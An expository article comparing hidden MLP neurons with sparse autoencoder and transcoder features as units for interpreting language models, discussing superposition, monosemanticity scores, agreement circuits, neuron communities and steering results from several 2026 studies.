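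Categories also shared experts with their members, as "animal" did with specific animals, and this pattern disappeared when the team assigned random words to the categories. Specific concepts usually shared more experts with each other than with their category. For example, "motorcycle" and "bicycle" had more experts in common than either had with "vehicle". The hierarchy was already stable at about step 4,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and model size made little difference.

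Similar contexts might explain why "cat" and "dog" share experts. Sentences about either animal often mention owners, food and vets, and a neuron that responded to any of these would count as an expert for both. Spelling can't explain the overlap, because the two words have no letters in common. The distinction between a concept and its context may not matter much for animals, since people's sense of similarity may also depend partly on which things appear together. It matters more for grammar, because "walked" and "walks" can appear in nearly identical contexts and still differ in tense.

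## Is the individual neuron the right unit to study?

A search for past-tense neurons returns a best match even if the model has no neuron for the past tense. In the early 2020s, many researchers came to expect that most concepts have no neuron of their own, and turned to units that are trained separately, such as the features of sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several teams returned to hidden MLP neurons and found that they work better than much of the field had assumed.

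### The argument from superposition

The case against studying individual neurons starts with two premises. The first is that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activations, so a weighted sum of neurons gives the feature's strength. The second is that text has many more features than a layer has neurons. An article about Claude 3 Sonnet in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, treats these as separate hypotheses (linear representation and superposition), and a model could satisfy the first without the second.

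The extra features fit only if few of them are active at once. Each hidden layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. Two random directions in a space of that size have a cosine similarity (0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical) that varies around zero with a standard deviation of

1/√14,336 ≈ 0.008

Suppose every feature has a random direction and a strength of 1 when active. If 100 other features are active, they add noise of about √100 × 0.008 ≈ 0.08 to the reading of past tense, which is tolerable compared with a signal of 1. If 10,000 other features are active, the noise is about 0.8 and the reading is nearly useless.

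Single neurons would be poor detectors in such a layer. With 100 other features active, even the neuron with the largest weight on past tense would have an AUROC of only about 0.61, because the other features would change its activation more than past tense would.

But a layer with more features than neurons doesn't have to use random directions. It could represent each common feature, such as plural number, with its own neuron and have only the rare features share neurons. Researchers therefore have to measure how much neurons mix unrelated features, and the early measurements were discouraging. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study in which single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Researchers later counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

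Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) then used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cammarata points out in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the research company Goodfire, that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Learned features also scored higher than neurons in automated tests on larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) accept that result in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, although they defend neurons.

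### A score for separating concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE units with a model's own dimensions by asking how differently each unit behaves on different concepts. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations on concept i, M the average of the k distributions, and H the entropy in bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the unit's score are

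JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

D is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if its activations on different concepts never overlap. A unit that fires on 90% of nouns and 10% of verbs fires half the time when averaged over the two classes, so H(M) is 1 bit, while its entropy within each class is 0.47 bits. The JSD is 0.53 and D is 0.73. A unit that fires on 60% of nouns and 40% of verbs has a D of only 0.17.

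The layer's score is the average of D over all its units. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Units | Part of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own dimensions | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 units | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 units | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

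The SAEs score higher than the model's own dimensions on all five datasets, but one scoring rule favours them. A unit that is active for only one concept automatically gets a D of 1. An SAE unit that fires once in the whole dataset qualifies, but a dimension of the model's hidden state almost never does, because its value is almost never exactly zero. If 30% of the smaller SAE's units scored 1 for this reason and the rest scored no better than the model's dimensions, its part-of-speech score would still be 0.54. We don't know how many units the rule affected, so the size of the SAEs' advantage is uncertain.

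A unit can also score highly on D while responding to several concepts. For example, a unit whose activation was always 1 on nouns, 2 on verbs and 3 on adjectives would have a perfect score. Fereidouni and colleagues regard such a unit as monosemantic because its activation reveals which concept is present, but someone looking for a unit that responds only to nouns would disagree.

The SAEs also did better on a cruder measure. For each of four parts of speech, the team listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. In the base model, about 38% of these units were on all four lists, compared with about 18% in the smaller SAE. However, a dimension that is large on every token will be on all four lists whether or not it responds to grammar.

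The most important limitation is that Fereidouni and colleagues define a neuron as a dimension of the hidden state between layers, where the architecture doesn't single out a basis. Their results are good evidence against searching for concepts in those dimensions one at a time, but the researchers didn't test hidden MLP neurons.

### Agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when they used the MLP's hidden neurons instead of its outputs. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had usually treated the outputs as the "neurons", which the down-projection produces by mixing the hidden neurons together.

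A circuit here is a set of nodes that together produce a behaviour. Each node is one neuron at one position in the sentence, so the same neuron at two words counts twice. The measure m of the behaviour is the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers fix the nodes outside it at their mean activations and calculate

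faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the nodes fixed at their means. They also do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else intact:

completeness = (m(everything except C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the difference in logits is 4.5 for the whole model and 0.5 with all nodes fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.1 and the model without the circuit gives 0.7, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.90 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The researchers report both because a circuit can have high faithfulness even when a second circuit does the same job.

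Their other change was to the method for choosing nodes. Integrated gradients needs a separate backward pass through the model for each point at which it measures the slope of m (ten in this study), and its estimate can be noisy in deep networks. The alternative, RelP, needs only one pass. It compares a node's value on a sentence with its value on a counterpart, the same sentence with the other grammatical number:

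score = (value on the sentence − value on its counterpart) × slope of m

RelP calculates the slope in a simplified copy of the model that treats the attention weights, the normalisation and the nonlinear factor in the SiLU function as constants for that sentence. A gated neuron then becomes a product of two inputs, g and u. If g is 2 and u is 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each input by its slope and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the slopes through such products so that the contributions add up to the neuron's value. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose nodes and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

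With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates and tested them on 40 new pairs. The hidden neurons also did well without the paired sentences, and results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

A defender of SAEs can reply that a small circuit doesn't need single-purpose neurons. If a neuron responds to plural subjects and to chemical names, its response to chemical names never matters on sentences about secretaries and cars. Arora and colleagues inspected individual neurons and found some support for each side. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is close to a textbook concept. One in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative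 on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Both responses relate to plurality, but neither "plural noun" nor "plural verb" would describe the neuron well.

### Learned features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons inside transcoders, an alternative to SAEs. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a large set of rarely active features. Each feature has an encoder, the input direction it responds to, and a decoder, the direction it adds to the output.

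A gated neuron has a similar pair of directions. Its output direction is its column of the down-projection. For the input direction, let g and u be the neuron's gate and up projections. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g × u. Its slope with respect to the layer's input is then

u·w_gate + g·w_up

where w_gate and w_up are the neuron's rows of the two weight matrices. If g and u are about equally large, this direction is close to w_up + w_gate for positive activations and w_up − w_gate for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

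They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to the directions of the same neuron. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives the share of all feature firings that came from neuron features in some of them:

| Model | One layer, two thirds of the way up (similarity above 0.6) | Average for second half of layers (above 0.7) | Average for first half (above 0.7) |
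|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% | 53% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 55% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57% | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47% | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 34% | 24% |

The paper's main claim, that neuron features account for over half of the activations in late layers, is therefore true of many transcoders, but it depends on the threshold and on which layers count as late. Neuron features make up a much smaller share of the number of features. In the Gemma 3 4B layer in the first column, they were 8.9% of the features but fired far more often than the others.

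Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature that appears in just one of the two is more likely to be an accident of training. With 32,000 features, the two transcoders shared about 9,800, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features, they shared 22,000, and just under half of them were neuron features.

Those transcoders allowed a fixed number of features to be active on each token. Most of the open transcoders in the study are of another type, JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. Two of these, with 262,000 features each, had about 67,000 features in common, and at most 13,000 of those could have been neuron features. The paper doesn't explain the other shared features, so its claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the model is too strong.

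A separate test supports neuron features more clearly. The researchers compared how a small change in a layer's input changed the transcoder's output and the MLP's output, again using cosine similarity. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features. So most of the transcoder's features did little to reproduce how the layer responds to its input.

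Transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more accurately than the strongest neurons did. But when the researchers replaced the full MLPs with only those neurons and trained a linear correction for each layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures in Gemma 3 4B.

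### A high score without a bigram neuron

If features are spread across neurons at random, a probe that can use only one neuron should do badly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested single-neuron probes on 113 classification tasks covering sentiment, language, code and other topics. In Gemma 3 4B, the chosen neuron had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.849 for the chosen transcoder feature. Neurons did better on 70 tasks and transcoder features on 18, with the rest too close to call. Neurons also did better in the other models. An AUROC of 0.877 is far above the 0.61 in the example of random directions, so the way features are spread across neurons can't be that random for concepts like these.

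Transcoders were better at recognising bigrams, pairs of words such as "public health". The researchers tested 1,500 bigrams, using text that contained only one of the two words as negative examples. They also checked whether the single unit that a probe chose for each bigram really responded to it, by finding the text in a large corpus that activated the unit most. The AUROCs are ranges over the first six layers.

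| Units | AUROC, one unit | AUROC, eight units | Top example contains the bigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.98–0.99 | 1.00 | 21.7% |

The paper's text gives an average AUROC of 0.988 for neurons, but this figure fits its results for groups of eight neurons rather than for single ones. Either way, the neurons' strongest activations were almost never on the bigram they were chosen to detect. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on "public health", 1 on text with only one of the two words, and 8 on "customs officer". Its AUROC in the test is 1, because the negative examples don't include "customs officer". The three "social security" neurons behave in much the same way.

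The check on top examples is strict, and transcoders don't always pass it either. A plainer type of transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had about the same AUROC as the one in the table, but its top examples contained the bigram only 2.6% of the time. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small MLPs (the experts). The top example contained the bigram for 20.1% of the neurons chosen from the experts. Such models have many more neurons, which may leave room for more specialised ones.

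A small test with colour words gave a similar result. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a much more selective detector of "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons mix concepts and that transcoders can separate those concepts.

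### Small groups that work together

Despite their weakness with bigrams in early layers, neurons there can be useful for detecting word endings. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) identified a group of nine neurons in layers 0 to 6 of Llama 3.1 8B that detects the plural "-s", and a group of eight in the first two layers that detects the adverb ending "-ly".

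The researchers grouped neurons without starting from a list of concepts. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the slope of the predicted token's log-probability and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into "communities".

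They tested each community on new prompts, using KL divergence to measure how far an ablation moved the model's next-token probabilities (0 means no change). One community of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". These are the median results for 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | KL divergence |
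|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four that are active on most prompts | 3.15 |
| All except those four and the six | 0.053 |

Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers almost preserved the model's predictions. Removing just the six harmed the predictions more than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the other neurons kept promoting words that don't fit. For example, the model's prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial", which doesn't fit after "an".

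No single neuron in this community is indispensable. When the researchers kept only the six and the four always-active neurons, removing any one of the six left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, so ablating one neuron at a time would have missed the whole mechanism. Keeping only the layer 14 neuron out of the six still achieved most of the reduction in divergence, to 0.68 from 4.56 with none of the six. Other communities depend much more on one member. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

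Communities of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Requiring one community to account for at least twelve layers reduced the 10.3% to 3.3%. Grammatical communities made up only 2.9% of the classified communities but covered 15.3% of the prompts that any classified community explained.

Critics of the neuron approach can point to the other 90% of prompts. The researchers reply that their method misses some communities because it uses only the last token of each prompt and, in any one run of the clustering, puts each neuron in only one community. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that small groups of neurons would explain the remaining prompts. The results also give a reason to study groups rather than single neurons, since a search for the best "an" neuron would find the one in layer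 14 but miss its five partners.

### What counts as one job

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a neuron to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who had worked on some of the early evidence for superposition in vision models, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread it. In the best-known example, a car feature seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs in a way that let later layers recover it. Cammarata reports that no later layer uses that combination of neurons. In a version of the same vision model with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

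Cammarata instead attributes most apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's response spreads from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

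Even if the 90% figure is right, fewer than 90% of neurons may match a concept on a linguist's list, because a neuron can be easy to understand and still have a low IoU with every concept on it. On Cammarata's account, a neuron for "diy" and "do it yourself" has a single function, but it has low precision for any label based on spelling. The neuron for coordinated phrases and foreign plurals also has low precision for grammatical labels.

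Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approach the question from the neuron's output, the fixed direction it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

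Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This addresses one version of the superposition argument but not the bigram result, because a neuron might always promote the same word and still be useless for telling which of several phrases is in the text. Such a neuron would score badly as a detector, but it could still give a clear indication of what the model is about to write.

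### Strong activations and weak ones

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much the choice of activations matters. They showed a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked it which unit another excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the excerpts came from across the activation range, neurons did noticeably worse. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same neuron depending on which activations they examine.

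Weaker activations matter less if the model makes little use of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its effect through the highest 3% and lowest 3% of its activations.

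They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in several ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even an overly broad description would rarely fail it. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

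The 92.2% figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The largest, Gemma 3 27B, has about 1.33 million hidden MLP neurons, so it needs nearly 290,000 of them per token.

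That number is much larger than the 200 neurons for agreement because the two measure different things. Keeping the loss low requires preserving everything the model needs to predict any token, including topic, spelling and style. The agreement circuit has to preserve only the difference between two verb forms, in sentences built from a few templates. A model can therefore use hundreds of thousands of neurons on a token and still handle verb number with a few hundred. This makes the LessWrong result a good objection to trying to understand a whole model neuron by neuron, but a weaker objection to looking for the neurons behind a particular grammatical choice.

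### Describing a model and controlling it

A good description of a unit doesn't guarantee that changing the unit will have the expected effect, so how well units control the model's output has to be compared separately. Arora and colleagues found one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active when the model is about to name a state capital. They asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

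In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained methods. The neurons steered models about as well. They usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword or similarity searches. A trained probe is therefore likely to be the better detector when labelled sentences are available, as they are for tense and number, even where a neuron steers just as well.

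The strongest evidence for SAEs in control comes from Fereidouni and colleagues, who tried to remove one concept from a model while preserving the others. Their method estimates the probability that an activation x came from the unwanted concept and reduces the activation accordingly:

new activation = x · (1 − p(concept | x))

This intervention leaves values far from the concept's usual range unchanged. The researchers scored each intervention by how much more it harmed the target concept than the others. SAE units did better than residual-stream dimensions in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in only 19 of 40 when the researchers set whole units to zero. The advantage thus depended on adjusting each activation by the right amount. Here too, the comparison was with residual-stream dimensions, not hidden MLP neurons.
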